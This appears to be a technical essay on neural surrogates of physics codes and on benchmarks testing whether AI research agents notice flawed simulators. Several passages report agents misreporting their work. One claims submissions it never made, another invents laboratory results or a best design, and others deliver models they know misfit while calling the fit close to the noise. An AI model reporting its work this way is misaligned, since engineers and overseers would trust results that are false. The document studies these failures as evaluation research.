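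$$T \approx 20 + (T_0-20)\,(1 - 0.01952\,t + 0.0001493\,t^2).$$

The surrogate matches the code to within 1.5 °C throughout that range. Suppose also that experimenters have validated the code by tracking a ball's temperature for three hours, starting at 65 °C.

| Start and duration | In the training range? | In the tested regime? | Surrogate | Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65 °C, 20 minutes | Yes | Yes | 50.1 °C | 50.2 °C |
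| 800 °C, 20 minutes | Yes | No | 542 °C | 543 °C |
| 65 °C, 120 minutes | No | Yes | 56.3 °C | 24.1 °C |
| 800 °C, 120 minutes | No | No | 650 °C | 91 °C |

Measurements support the 20-minute prediction from 65 °C. At 120 minutes the surrogate is badly wrong, because its formula predicts that the ball starts warming again after about 65 minutes. Running the code would expose this error at once.

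The 20-minute run from 800 °C is more dangerous. The surrogate and the code agree to within a degree, which makes the answer look reliable, but both leave out radiation, and the real ball would be much cooler than either predicts. For the 120-minute run from 800 °C, going back to the code changes the answer from 650 °C to 91 °C. This would feel like a successful correction, but no measurements support 91 °C either.

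A case similar to the 20-minute run from 800 °C has occurred in fusion research. *Deep-Learning based surrogate models for plasma exhaust simulations* (2026) describes a surrogate trained on simplified simulations of the plasma leaving a tokamak. Its developers compared it with more detailed simulations of ITER, a large tokamak under construction in France, at settings within the surrogate's range. For the same gas inputs, the surrogate predicted much higher temperatures, sometimes by several orders of magnitude. Rescaling the gas inputs brought the two much closer, but this shows only better agreement with another simulation.

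Leaving the training range doesn't always make $\epsilon$ large. *DKEKAN* (2026) presents a surrogate trained on plasmas from EAST, a Chinese tokamak. On ITER-like plasmas far outside that training data, its error relative to its parent code stayed at the percent level. But ITER hasn't operated yet, so there are no measurements from it to check the parent code against.

Researchers disagree about whether a surrogate can be more accurate than its code. *Axioms for Model Fidelity Evaluation* (2025) states as an axiom that it can't. *Neural Emulator Superiority* (2025) reports counterexamples in which networks trained on a coarse solver came closer to a high-fidelity reference than the solver did. In those cases $\epsilon$ cancelled part of the solver's numerical error. *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back* (2026) adds that this isn't guaranteed and depends on the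 equations, the network and the kind of error. A network also probably can't learn about radiation from runs of a code that leaves it out.

### The Livermore design assistant

*Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy* (Shachar, Fernández-Godino and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of an agent using a surrogate for design. In the kind of fusion it studies, X-rays heat the outside of a small capsule until it blows off, which drives the hydrogen fuel inwards. The fuel ignites if it gets hot and dense enough. The agents had to choose the thicknesses of five layers in the capsule.

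A MARBL run of such a capsule takes about five minutes. The system can launch these runs itself, and training a surrogate for five parameters typically takes about 3,000 of them. The trained surrogate returns a prediction in about two microseconds. It gives the agent plots of the fuel's temperature against its areal density (density multiplied by radius), with a curve marking the ignition threshold. The agent uses these plots to decide which designs to try next.

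It did this for nine rounds of 20 designs. One design in the first round crossed the threshold, 15 did in the second, and all 20 did in the last. The agent learned to get good scores from the surrogate, but the final 20 out of 20 is weaker evidence than it appears.

The last 20 designs were nearly identical. The gas region's size ranged only from 550 to 575 micrometres, and each of the other four thicknesses varied by at most 6 micrometres. If the surrogate overestimated the performance of one of these designs, it probably overestimated the performance of all of them.

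The agent also reported two different areal densities for its best design. Its summary gives 0.21 grams per square centimetre, but the final table lists the same five thicknesses at 0.18. A trained network normally gives the same output for the same input, so the agent may have misread a plot. The discrepancy is as large as the full range of scores in the final round, where the 20 designs scored between 0.17 and 0.20.

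Shachar and colleagues do not report running MARBL on the winning design, though a run would have taken about five minutes. They do say that their work concerns design in simulation, and that before it could guide real experiments it would need calibration to experimental data, uncertainty estimates, treatment of model discrepancy, and validation against measurements.

### The successor on fluid instabilities

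In *Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Design Exploration on High Performance Computing*, Menon, Jekel and colleagues (2026) applied a newer version of the assistant to instabilities that can ruin a fusion capsule. In one study, a copper plate hits a copper target at 2 kilometres per second, and bumps on the target's far side grow into jets. Four numbers, each between −0.25 and 0.25 centimetres, describe the bumps. The surrogate was built from 1,024 MARBL runs and takes 10 milliseconds to run, while MARBL takes 30 minutes. Its average error was under 5% on designs held out of training.

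All five of the agent's attempts to minimize the jet found the best design in fewer than 40 evaluations. Its attempts to maximize the jet settled on a good design that wasn't quite the best, with values alternating between the extremes (0.25, −0.25, 0.25, −0.25). The agent remarked that the best values were on the boundary of the permitted range.

A surrogate is likely to have little training data near a corner like this. If the 1,024 training runs were spread evenly, there is only about a 10% chance that any of them fell close to this design, meaning within a tenth of the range on each of the four inputs. An average error of 5% across the whole range is therefore a poor guide to the error at the corner. In this case, full simulations confirmed that alternating extremes produce the largest jets. Menon and colleagues recommend this approach in general, exploring with the surrogate and then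 checking the best candidates with the code.

The team's largest study used no surrogate. The agents managed about 1,800 MARBL runs of 10 to 15 minutes each on one of the world's fastest supercomputers. This removes the surrogate's error, but the results are still limited by MARBL's tested regime.

### What a surrogate's error bars cover

Many surrogates give an uncertainty with each prediction, which would solve much of the problem if that uncertainty grew reliably outside the training range. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, tested four methods on a simple curve with one input: a Gaussian process; a Bayesian neural network, which treats the network's weights as uncertain; an ensemble of networks that the training pushes to differ from one another; and conformal prediction, which sets the width of the error bars from a model's errors on held-out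 data.

Inside the training range, all four methods had roughly the right coverage, meaning that their error bars contained the true value about as often as they should. When the test included points outside the range, coverage was wrong for all four. Haußmann and colleagues conclude that error bars outside the range mostly reflect each method's built-in assumptions. They add that some methods, such as a Gaussian process with carefully chosen settings, can do better close to the data. One toy curve can't show how large the problem is for real surrogates, but the methods fail for reasons that apply more widely.

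Conformal prediction assumes that new cases resemble the held-out ones. For the cooling-ball surrogate, its simplest version would give an error bar of at most 1.5 °C, since no held-out run of up to 30 minutes has a larger error. But for the ball that starts at 65 °C, the surrogate differs from the code by 32 °C at 120 minutes.

A Gaussian process widens its error bars away from the data, but only up to a ceiling. With a single training run at $x_1$ and one common choice of settings, its standard deviation is

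$$\sigma(x) = s\,\sqrt{1-e^{-(x-x_1)^2/\ell^2}}.$$

The modeller chooses $s$ and $\ell$ or fits them to the training data. At a distance of $\ell$ from the training run, $\sigma$ is $0.80\,s$, and at $2\ell$ it is $0.99\,s$. Beyond that it stays at about $s$, even if the surrogate's true error keeps growing.

The networks in an ensemble can all be wrong in the same way, so their agreement doesn't prove much, but their disagreement is a useful warning. *Neural network surrogate of QuaLiKiz using JET experimental data* (2021) uses disagreement to flag regions with few training examples. *A trust layer for fast pedestal-stability surrogates* (2026) gives an example that a simple range check would have missed. Its surrogate predicts whether the edge of a plasma is stable, and the developers tried it on a plasma from DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. All the overall inputs were inside the training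 range, but the spread between five networks was 0.053, above the alarm threshold of 0.030. The pressure turned out to fall off from the centre much more steeply than in the training examples.

All these error bars describe only the gap between the surrogate and the code. For the ball 20 minutes after it starts at 800 °C, the members of a well-trained ensemble would all predict about 543 °C, so the stated uncertainty would be small. That would be a correct estimate of $\epsilon$, but someone who took it as the uncertainty in the real ball's temperature would be badly misled.

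### Surrogate misuse

Surrogate misuse means relying on a surrogate's output for a claim that its training runs can't support. The most obvious form is querying it outside the range of its training inputs. When Jekel and colleagues moved the inputs just 10% outside that range, the predicted boundaries between materials blurred and pockets of material disappeared. Further out, every output went to zero.

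A person looking at the pictures would notice this, but an optimiser given only the jet length may not detect it. If it is minimising that length, it could rate a picture with no copper as a perfect design.

Running a surrogate for longer than the simulations it was trained on has similar effects. In *Towards Spatio-Temporal Extrapolation of Phase-Field Simulations with Convolution-Only Neural Networks* (2026), a surrogate increasingly underestimated how much of an alloy remained once it ran past its training period.

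Some software prevents a surrogate from extrapolating by clipping its inputs to the range it was trained on. TORAX, a tokamak simulator, contains a routine that does this, with an optional margin beyond the training limits. If the limit is 10 with no margin and an agent asks about 12, it gets the answer for 10. This avoids wild outputs, but the agent may record the answer as the result for 12. *TGLF-NN model in TRANSP*, a manual page from the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, documents an option that clips inputs and prints a warning for each one outside the training range.

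Another misuse is to keep using a surrogate after the code has changed. A surrogate imitates one version of the code, run with one set of options. *Fast modeling of turbulent transport in fusion plasmas using neural networks* (2019) describes a surrogate trained on 300 million calculations by QuaLiKiz, a plasma turbulence code. The largest mismatch between the surrogate and QuaLiKiz arose because they used different rules for the plasma's rotation. In Google's solar-panel search, a surrogate trained before one of the repairs to the optics code would have kept rewarding the exploit that the repair removed.

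People and agents also report surrogate output as simulation results. In the Livermore capsule study, eight of the first 20 designs returned no results. The agent suggested "solver non-convergence" as a possible cause and called the other results "successful simulations". But that round appears to have run on the surrogate, a neural network, which has no solver to fail. Readers who see the word "simulation" will assume that a code enforced conservation of mass and energy, but this surrogate doesn't enforce either.

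### Recommended practice and its limits

Running the full code at the optimum, as Menon and colleagues recommend, is the most useful check. It usually takes little compute, because it needs only a handful of runs, even after a search that may have queried the surrogate millions of times. It can't detect errors that the surrogate learned from the code. It also can't recover good designs that the surrogate scored too low, because nobody reruns those.

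Developers should also hold out test cases near the edges of the training range, preferably including some from separate studies, because randomly chosen test cases can make a surrogate look more accurate than it is. *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver* (Thümmler and Kuroda, 2026) describes networks trained to replace one computationally demanding step in a simulation of a collapsing star. On held-out data from the same simulation, a network explained at least 87% of the variation in the energy change. On data from a separate run at higher resolution, the share fell to between 6% and 32%.

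Good test results may not predict how well a surrogate performs in use. When Thümmler and Kuroda put their networks into the running simulation, each output became part of the next step's input, so errors built up. One network that had explained 98% of the variation in tests crashed the simulation within two steps. They also compared fourteen networks and found that, among networks of the same type, accuracy on held-out data had no clear relation to how long the simulation ran without crashing.

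A surrogate's record should include the limits of the simulation code it was trained on. Jakeman and colleagues recommend documenting where the training data came from, how accurate they are, and how the developers handled failed runs. For an agent's surrogate, the record should also give the code's version, its options and closure models, and its tested regime for each quantity of interest. Without this information, a later user can check whether a query falls within the training range, but not whether the code was tested against measurements there.

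If the simulation code crashes on certain extreme designs, those designs will be missing from the surrogate's training data. The surrogate will still produce plausible numbers for them, without the warning that a crash would have given. Jakeman and colleagues also warn against confusing validation with cross-validation, which tests a model on data similar to its training data. An agent may call a surrogate "validated" when nobody has compared its predictions with measurements.

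Developers can also add a gate that sends doubtful queries back to the full code. This saves time only if most queries aren't doubtful. If the network costs a fraction $r$ of the full calculation and the gate sends back a fraction $d$ of the queries, the average cost is

$$d + (1-d)\,r,$$

even if the gate itself costs nothing. Thümmler and Kuroda's network had $r=0.17$, and their gate sent back between 96.8% and 99.7% of queries, because the simulation kept drifting into states far from the training data. With $d=0.981$, the average cost is 0.984, a saving of only 1.6% on that step. Once they included the gate's own cost, the whole simulation ran 4% to 6% slower than it did without the network.

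The gate didn't guarantee accuracy either. One gated run never crashed, but its density error had grown to about 20% after 6,000 steps. This kind of gate also compares queries only with the surrogate's training data, so it would accept the 20-minute run from 800 °C.

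## Do agents notice that a simulator is wrong?

An engineer who saw the cooling-ball code applied at 800 °C would probably object that a ball that hot glows and so must be losing heat by radiation. Research agents were trained on plenty of physics and could raise the same objection. In the autumn of 2026, several groups published tests of whether they do.

An agent has to do more than notice that the code is wrong. Suppose it has readings from a real ball that started at 800 °C, and fits the code's constant $k$ to them. The best fit will be too hot at first and too cool later. The agent may notice this pattern, may name radiation as the cause, and may correct for it, for example by using only the readings from after the ball has cooled below 80 °C. If it can't correct for radiation, it may decline to report a confident value of $k$.

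An agent can have one of these abilities and lack another. One agent might use only the cool readings because the code happens to fit them, without considering radiation. Another might write a good paragraph about radiation and then report the value of $k$ from the bad fit.

### The heated plate

The most careful test comes from *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026), a paper from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. It gave agents a standard laboratory problem in which a heater warms the front of a plate of unknown material and the rear loses heat to the air. The agent must find the plate's conductivity $k$ (how easily heat flows through it), its heat capacity (how much heat it stores) and its heat-transfer coefficient (how fast the rear loses heat).

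The agent starts with temperature readings from one experiment and a simulator of heat flow through the plate. It can design four more experiments, choosing the heater power, duration and thermometer positions. For each property, it reports an estimate and a range it is 95% sure contains the true value. It also predicts the temperature in an experiment it can't run, at three times the permitted power and duration.

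The "real" plate is a simulation with a finer grid and sometimes extra physics, so the researchers know the right answers exactly. In the tasks that matter most here, the agent's simulator leaves out something the "real" plate has: conductivity that changes with temperature, a glued joint inside the plate, radiation from the hot face, or heat loss through the sides. Other tasks involve data that can't determine all three properties, a grid or time step that is too coarse, or a choice of simulators. In about 30% of the tasks nothing is wrong, which helps identify agents that distrust everything.

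Weston and colleagues grade each range with an interval score. If the range runs from $l$ to $u$ and the true value is $y$, all as base-10 logarithms, the score is

$$(u-l) + 40\,(l-y)_+ + 40\,(y-u)_+.$$

The subscript $+$ means that a negative amount counts as zero. A range that contains the true value therefore scores its width, and one that misses it scores its width plus 40 times its distance from the true value. Lower scores are better.

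On one practice task the true conductivity was 0.70. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported a range from 0.80 to 1.75. On a logarithmic scale, this range is 0.340 wide and misses the true value by 0.058, so it scored $0.340 + 40 \times 0.058 = 2.66$. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reported 0.68 to 0.72 and scored 0.025. A much wider range of 0.35 to 1.40 would have scored 0.60, which is worse than Astra's score but far better than Opus's.

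Because of the factor of 40, an agent minimizes its expected penalty by reporting the range it believes has a 95% chance of containing the true value. Raising the top of a range by a small amount always adds that amount to the penalty, but removes 40 times as much if the true value lies above the range. The two effects balance when the chance of the true value lying above the range is 1 in 40, or 2.5%. The same holds at the bottom, which leaves 95% inside. The instructions also warned the agents that a narrow range that missed would get a large penalty, and a needlessly wide one a small penalty.

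### Nine models on 93 tasks

Nine models attempted 93 tasks three times each, for a total of 2,511 episodes. The newer models handled the procedural traps well. Opus 5.5, for instance, had 100% coverage both on tasks with a coarse solver and on tasks where the right simulator was one of the available options.

On the 38 tasks where the simulator was missing physics and no correct one was available, the results were very different:

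| Model | Coverage of its 95% ranges | Named the missing physics | Ran a low-power experiment | Based its answer on one dataset | Misfit of its final fit, relative to noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99% | 89% | 50% | 94% | 1.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 66% | 70% | 96% | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 35% | 8% | 39% | 21 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 25% | 42% | 56% | 16 |
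| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49% | 14% | 7% | 19% | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 3% | 17% | 4% | 28 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38% | 14% | 31% | 28% | 14 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22% | 0% | 3% | 0% | 30 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 20% | 0% | 28% | 1% | 21 |

These figures are for each model's default settings. The 95% ranges from the seven weaker models were wrong between 38% and 80% of the time, depending on the model.

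All the agents had access to evidence of a problem, because the fitting tool reports the misfit at each thermometer. Opus's final fit typically missed the readings by 21 times the noise. Weston and colleagues didn't separately score whether agents noticed the problem. However, a keyword search found terms for the missing effect in 59% of Opus's conclusions, while two language models acting as judges agreed in only 35% of cases that Opus had given it as the explanation. Opus seems to have mentioned the missing effect fairly often without concluding that it explained the misfit.

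Identifying the missing physics didn't guarantee an accurate range. When Opus identified it, its ranges contained the true value 77% of the time. Astra's ranges contained the true value 100% of the time when it identified the missing physics and 82% when it didn't. Astra identified heat loss through the sides in only one of 33 episodes, but its ranges on those tasks contained the true value 85% of the time, compared with 35% for Opus.

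Greater caution does not seem to explain why the two successful models did better. Opus's typical estimate was off by about 17%, with a range of about 8% either side, while Astra's was off by about 0.2%, with a narrower range of about 3% either side.

### Finding conditions where the simulator works

Astra and Fable did well because they designed experiments that the flawed simulator could describe accurately, and took their answers from those. In the practice task above, the researchers wanted the plate's conductivity at room temperature. The conductivity rose with temperature, but the simulator treated it as constant, so experiments that heated the plate strongly would give the value for a hot plate. Astra added experiments with gentle heating, which kept the plate close enough to room temperature that the change in conductivity hardly mattered.

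Opus ran only experiments with strong heating and reported a compromise conductivity of 1.2, when the true value was 0.70. Two of its fits gave different conductivities at different amounts of heating, and extending a straight line through them to zero heating would have given 0.71.

Different flaws call for different experiments. Heat takes time to reach the sides of the plate, so a short experiment can end before side losses matter. Radiation rises steeply with temperature, so heating gently and briefly helps. When the plate had a glued joint, Astra put thermometers inside it, found an excess temperature drop between one quarter and one half of the way through, and estimated the conductivity from the material on either side.

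A gentle experiment doesn't help if the agent then ignores the result. Sonnet 5.5 ran a gentle experiment in 48 episodes, but in 37 of them it based its final answer on data that the simulator couldn't match. Its coverage in those 37 was 49%.

With this strategy, the agent finds a small region where the simulator agrees with measurements and stays inside it. A careful user of a legacy code would want an agent to do this, but it requires new experiments and a question that can be answered from inside the region. The peak temperature in a reactor accident, unlike conductivity at room temperature, cannot be measured under mild conditions.

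### Good predictions from wrong properties

Astra and the newer Claude models also predicted the result of the experiment they couldn't run. The measurement fell within their stated range in every episode with missing physics, including those where their conductivities were badly wrong.

The glued joint shows how this can happen. Once temperatures have settled, the temperature drop across a plate of thickness $L$ carrying a heat flow $q$ per unit area is

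$$\Delta T = q\left(\frac{L}{k} + R\right),$$

where $R$ is the resistance of the joint. The simulator has no joint, so it uses $\Delta T = qL/k'$, and the fit chooses a false conductivity $k'$ that makes the two equal. If the joint adds 14% to the resistance of the plate, $k'$ comes out 12% too low, which is the size of the error in one of the examples that Weston and colleagues show.

At three times the power, both expressions triple, so the prediction is still exact. But if an engineer uses $k'$ to design a plate twice as thick, again with one joint, the true resistance is 2.14 times that of the original plate's material without the joint, and the simulator gives 2.28, about 6.5% too high. The false conductivity made up for the missing joint only for the original plate thickness, much as the fitted constant in O'Hagan's simple machine absorbed some of the friction.

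An agent's correct prediction at triple power therefore shows that its fitted simulator works for that plate at that power, but it is much weaker evidence that the constants describe the material. A prediction also counts as correct whenever the measurement falls inside the stated range, which is more likely when the range is wide.

### What hints and extra reasoning changed

The weaker models might have been able to do the right thing but failed to do it unprompted. To test this, Weston and colleagues added a paragraph of advice to the instructions for Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 5.5.

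One version of the instructions told the models that the fitting tool's ranges were calculated as if the simulator were right, and that they should widen those ranges to allow for the simulator's errors. This had no detectable effect on any of the three models. Another version listed good scientific practices, such as looking for patterns in the misfit. It slightly improved Opus's results, but not those of the other two models.

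A third version described Astra's strategy outright: look for conditions where the simulator is accurate, confirm that it fits, and use those data. The models followed this advice, and their scores improved by a factor of 1.6 to 2.5. Coverage rose by at most 7 percentage points, because the ranges narrowed as the estimates got better. The benefit for Opus depended on what the simulator was missing:

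| Missing physics | Astra's coverage | Opus's coverage | Opus's coverage with the strategy advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conductivity changes with temperature | 100% | 73% | 98% |
| Glued joint | 99% | 77% | 80% |
| Radiation | 93% | 70% | 63% |
| Heat loss through the sides | 85% | 35% | 32% |

"Heat gently" calls for a single change, and Opus could make it. The joint requires reasoning about where to put the thermometers, and the side losses require reasoning about timing. The researchers had written the advice after studying Astra's runs on the same tasks, so they fixed their analysis in advance and repeated the test on 63 new tasks. Scores improved by a factor of 1.7 to 2.2, and coverage again barely changed.

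More reasoning helped Opus far more than any of the advice. By default it wrote about 3,500 tokens (word fragments) per episode. At its second-highest reasoning setting it wrote 47,000, named the missing physics in 92% of episodes and reached 97% coverage. Unlike Astra, Opus relied mainly on choosing which of its existing data to trust, and even at its highest setting it ran a low-power experiment in only 18% of episodes.

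Sonnet and Haiku 5.5 reached 89% and 90% coverage at their highest settings. The older and open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) gained little or nothing. Qwen3.8 wrote about 70,000 tokens per episode by default and still had only 38% coverage. Fable's coverage dropped from 99% to 80% at its lowest setting.

The extra reasoning costs little compared with most large simulations. Opus cost $1.54 per episode at its second-highest setting, and Haiku cost $0.09 at its highest.

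It also brought a new failure. At its highest setting, Opus used up its text allowance in 33 of 198 episodes and never submitted an answer, though in 16 of these it wrote that it had submitted one. With the allowance doubled, 22 of the 33 episodes ended with a submission, so the limit explains most of the missing answers but not the false reports.

Agents in 2025 sometimes made up results. *URSA* describes one at Los Alamos National Laboratory that its developers asked to find useful alloys. It planned to melt, weld and test samples, then claimed to have done so. The developers told it repeatedly that it could not do laboratory work, but it kept reporting laboratory results. In another case, a faulty connection kept the agent from running the Helios code. The agent noted this, then wrote a summary with an invented best design and a plausible curve showing progress towards that design. Someone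 who read only the summary would have had no reason to doubt it.

### Naming the misfit and delivering anyway

In *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, Frochte and Schmidt (2026) treated agents as an engineering firm would treat an outside supplier. Each agent got a description of a device, some measurements and the size of the measurement noise, and had to return a calibrated model and a report. The models were written in Modelica, a language in which engineers connect components such as springs, masses and resistors. The agents chose the components themselves, so they built the simulator as well as fitting it.

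Four of the devices were simulated, including a mass on a spring and a battery-driven motor. Frochte and Schmidt accepted a model if its typical error in every experiment was at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the noise. Independent errors add as squares, so the model's own error could be at most as large as the noise. The agents didn't know the threshold, but they knew the noise and could have divided their errors by it.

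Sixteen language models took part, and nine produced at least one good fit. Of those nine models' 138 graded runs on the simulated devices, 80 succeeded and 58 failed. In 39 of the failures, the agent's fitted model did not match even the data used to fit it, with a median error of 3.6 times the noise.

The reports on those 39 runs show what the agents made of this:

- In 23, the agent named the misfit or a limitation of the model's structure, and delivered the model anyway. It often explained the misfit away as a property of the noise or of the component library.
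- In 10, it called the fit close to the noise, although its own numbers put it above the threshold.
- In four, it gave the numbers without comment.

Of the other two, one reported errors lower than Frochte and Schmidt could reproduce, and one reached its output limit before finishing. Two language models sorted the reports into these groups. They agreed on 35 of the 39, and the researchers settled the other four.

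In more than half of these failures, the agent had noticed something wrong and said so. Examining the misfit more closely was not a sign of a successful run either. On two of the devices, agents checked for patterns in the remaining errors in 19 of 22 such failures, compared with 16 of 38 successful runs.

The agents received the applied force as a list of samples. In 17 of the 22 failures, and in none of the successful runs, the agent joined the samples with straight lines, which turns a sudden step into a ramp and delays it. On one device, eight runs from three language models made this mistake, and all put the mass about 1% too low. On another, eight runs from four companies' models put it about 2.5% too low, and two of those agreed to four significant figures. An engineer who asked a second company's model to repeat the work could easily have taken that agreement as confirmation.

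Similar behaviour appears in other benchmarks of research agents. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that correctly diagnosed a broken baseline, didn't make the one-line fix, and opened its abstract with the claim that depended on that baseline. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), GPT-5.6-Sol acknowledged that it had not met its scientific objectives but still wrote the paper. *SIRIS* (2026), which concerns simulators of computer systems, cites work by Yang and colleagues in which agents recognised a conflict but still used a tool's corrupted output.

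Stating the threshold changed the agents' behaviour a good deal. Frochte and Schmidt retested three combinations of language model and device that had often failed in this way, with the acceptance rule written into the task. In some runs they also told the agent to repair any model whose error exceeded the threshold, or to say that it was delivering such a model. In 23 of the 24 runs with the rule, the agent compared its errors with the threshold, and no agent described a failing fit as close to the noise. Thirteen of these runs succeeded, against none of nine with the original text. In the successful runs, the agent had also found a better way to reconstruct the input, which the rule didn't mention. Frochte and Schmidt chose these combinations because of their earlier failures, so the gain elsewhere would probably be smaller.

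### When there is no misfit to notice

In the same study, one model of the battery-driven motor fitted the data but was physically impossible. Its errors were at most 1.03 times the noise in every experiment the agent had, and it passed five further tests that the agent never saw. Yet over the first experiment, the simulated motor delivered 59.2 kilojoules of mechanical energy from 31.4 kilojoules of electrical energy.

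A motor of this kind has one constant that sets both the voltage it generates when turning and the torque it produces from a current. The agent had split this into two constants, $k_e$ and $k_t$, and fitted them separately. The current $i$ then follows

$$L\frac{di}{dt} = U - Ri - k_e\,\omega,$$

where $U$ is the battery voltage, $R$ the resistance, $L$ the inductance and $\omega$ the speed. Multiplying $U$, $R$, $L$ and $k_e$ by the same number leaves the current unchanged, and the torque $k_t i$ with it. The measurements covered only current and speed, so no amount of similar data could have fixed that number. The fit landed on $k_e = 0.614$ and $k_t = 1.158$, and the ratio of mechanical to electrical power is $k_t/k_e$, or about 1.89.

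Of the 68 models with a motor, only this one broke the energy balance, and it came from a fairly small language model. But an agent that checked the misfit perfectly would still have passed it. Comparing the motor's input and output power exposes the error at once.

Some models that fitted well also failed when the device changed. In their study of a sled with friction, Frochte and Schmidt tried heavier sleds and stiffer springs, and made the same changes in each of 19 models that had met the threshold. Only six still met it in every experiment, because the original data had not fully determined the friction law.

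### Judging the code by reading and running it

An agent without measurements can still examine the code. In *Solver to System*, Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) collected 32 short solvers for heat flow, waves and fluid motion. They made a faulty copy of each that still ran, by flipping a sign, adding a spurious term or disabling an operation. Two of Google's models first judged each solver by reading it, and could then take up to six actions, such as editing and running the code.

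Gemini 3.7 Flash, with a high reasoning setting, was right 93% of the time from reading alone, and running the code added about two percentage points. When it rejected a faulty solver, it always identified at least one real defect. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash often reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. Even with reasoning on, 31% of its explanations for correct rejections missed every defect that mattered, as judged by another language model. These explanations typically blamed the wrong line for a simulation that blew up. The verdict would still stop a bad run, but an engineer who followed the explanation would fix the wrong thing.

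Running the code can also make an agent more confident in a mistake. In one case, Gemini 3.7 Flash examined a wave solver that contained a spurious force. It compared the faulty solver's saved output with the values it expected, found that they agreed within tolerance and declared the solver valid, but the comparison didn't test for the extra force. In early trials, some agents introduced a defect while editing a solver and then reported it as a fault in the original, so Berman and colleagues had to show the agents the original code again before accepting an answer.

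Weaker models often raise false alarms. In a separate task, eight open-weight models judged whether a solver's code, equations, description and output all described the same system. They reported a disagreement in 63% of cases with faulty code, but also in 47% of cases where everything agreed. At those rates, if one code in ten were faulty, only about 13% of the warnings would be correct, and engineers would soon stop reading them.

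### How far to trust an agent's own judgement

None of these systems resembles a legacy code very closely. The plate simulator treats heat as flowing in one direction, has three constants to fit, and is usually missing one piece of physics, whereas RELAP5 has dozens of closure models whose errors can overlap or cancel. Berman and colleagues describe their solvers as textbook-style, with an average of 58 lines. The faults in those solvers also differ in kind from those of a legacy code outside its tested regime, which may contain no wrong line. Finding the mistake in the cooling-ball code at 800 °C requires thinking of a term that the code leaves out.

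The plate and Modelica tests also gave the agents measurements that contradicted the simulator. Such measurements usually don't exist for a run outside the tested regime. Without a misfit to notice, the agent can't use Astra's strategy and has to rely on knowing the physics. These tests provide little evidence of how well agents do that when nobody has asked them to. Berman and colleagues asked directly whether each solver was valid, which strongly hinted that there might be a problem.

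All these agents were also trying to measure or describe something, and a flaw in the simulator didn't help them. An agent looking for the cheapest cooling loop benefits from a code that overestimates heat transfer, so it has less reason to look for the error. Agents could well be worse at noticing errors on such a task than on the plate, but none of these studies tested this.

However, the best results are good, and they came from models at their default settings. No human experts attempted the plate tasks, so nobody knows whether experts would have matched Fable's 99%. An organisation that refuses to use an agent's judgement at all may be replacing it with something worse.

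How strongly an agent's silence suggests that the simulator is sound depends on the model. Suppose one study in five uses a simulator with important physics missing, and the agent never raises a false alarm. If the agent names the missing physics as often as Opus did by default, its silence lowers the chance of a problem from 20% to about 14%. If it does so as often as Fable, its silence lowers the chance to about 3%. Opus with more reasoning would be close to Fable, so a reviewer who knows that a study used Claude Opus but not the reasoning setting can infer very little from the agent's silence.

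Those rates come from tests on a heated plate problem and may not hold for a reactor code. A laboratory could measure its own rates by switching off a known effect in its code, such as radiation, and giving the agent the altered version along with real test data. It would need to repeat the test whenever the agent's underlying model or settings changed. It should score the agent on what it delivers, since an agent that writes a good warning may still submit the altered code's result.

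## Automatic checks before, during and after a run

An automatic check works whether or not the agent notices a problem. Every workflow already checks whether the run finished, and agents often treat a finished run as a success. Two benchmarks from 2026 give an idea of how reliably finishing indicates success.

### How much a finished run shows

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result*, tested an agent built on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 30 engineering tasks about wind around buildings. The agent had to set up and run OpenFOAM, an open-source code for fluid flow, and submit its results. Up to 60 of the 100 points were for a complete and readable package, with run logs, raw output and a note of the conclusions. The other 40 were for the numbers. On most tasks, a separate program recalculated the reported figures from the raw output and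 compared them with a reference solution.

The agent scored at least 60 on 28 of the 30 tasks, but it earned points for its numbers on only six. About one in five of the packages that looked complete therefore earned any points for their numbers.

The benchmark mostly measures whether a reviewer could check the work at all. The agent can score zero for numbers that are correct. In one task it finished all three cases but left one case's raw wind speeds out of its list of evidence, so nobody could reproduce its main result. Numbers that earn points could still be wrong, because the references are OpenFOAM solutions too.

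*OSWorld-Science* (2026) reports better results. Twelve models operated scientific software by looking at screenshots and controlling the mouse and keyboard. They made 168 runs on OpenFOAM tasks, and 66 produced no result, which is an obvious failure. Of the 102 runs that left a real output file, 77 got full credit, 17 had well-formed but wrong content, and eight had an invalid file. So about one file in four was bad, compared with about four packages in five in the urban-wind study. Much of the gap probably comes from what each benchmark counts as a failure, but both rates are too high for completion to serve as the only check.

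### Before the run

An agent that writes unrestricted code can run a simulator with any settings, but a restricted tool lets it choose only a few and fills in the rest from a template. *AutoMOOSE* (Manna, Chan and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) describes such a tool for MOOSE, applied to simulations of how the small crystals, or grains, in a metal grow and absorb each other. A language model turns the user's request into a structured plan, and an ordinary program writes the input file from it. If the plan includes physics that no template covers, the tool returns an error.

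On eight core tasks, the template produced a valid input file every time. Without it, Claude Opus 4.8 produced valid files for five of the eight tasks on average, with a range of three to seven across attempts. Newer models may do better, but the template also produces the same file each time, which makes a study easier to repeat.

An error in a template also carries over to every input file made from it. One AutoMOOSE template contained placeholder values instead of copper's properties, which made the grain boundaries move far too easily. All four benchmark tasks that used it failed, although their input files had valid syntax. Checking grain-boundary mobility against a stored upper limit could have stopped these runs before they used any computer time.

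A program can apply a limit only if someone has recorded it as data. The RELAP5 manual lists Chen's test conditions in a table for human readers. A machine-readable version needs each quantity's name and unit, its lowest and highest tested values, the quantity of interest that range applies to, and the source. A checker can then compare these entries with the input file before the job starts.

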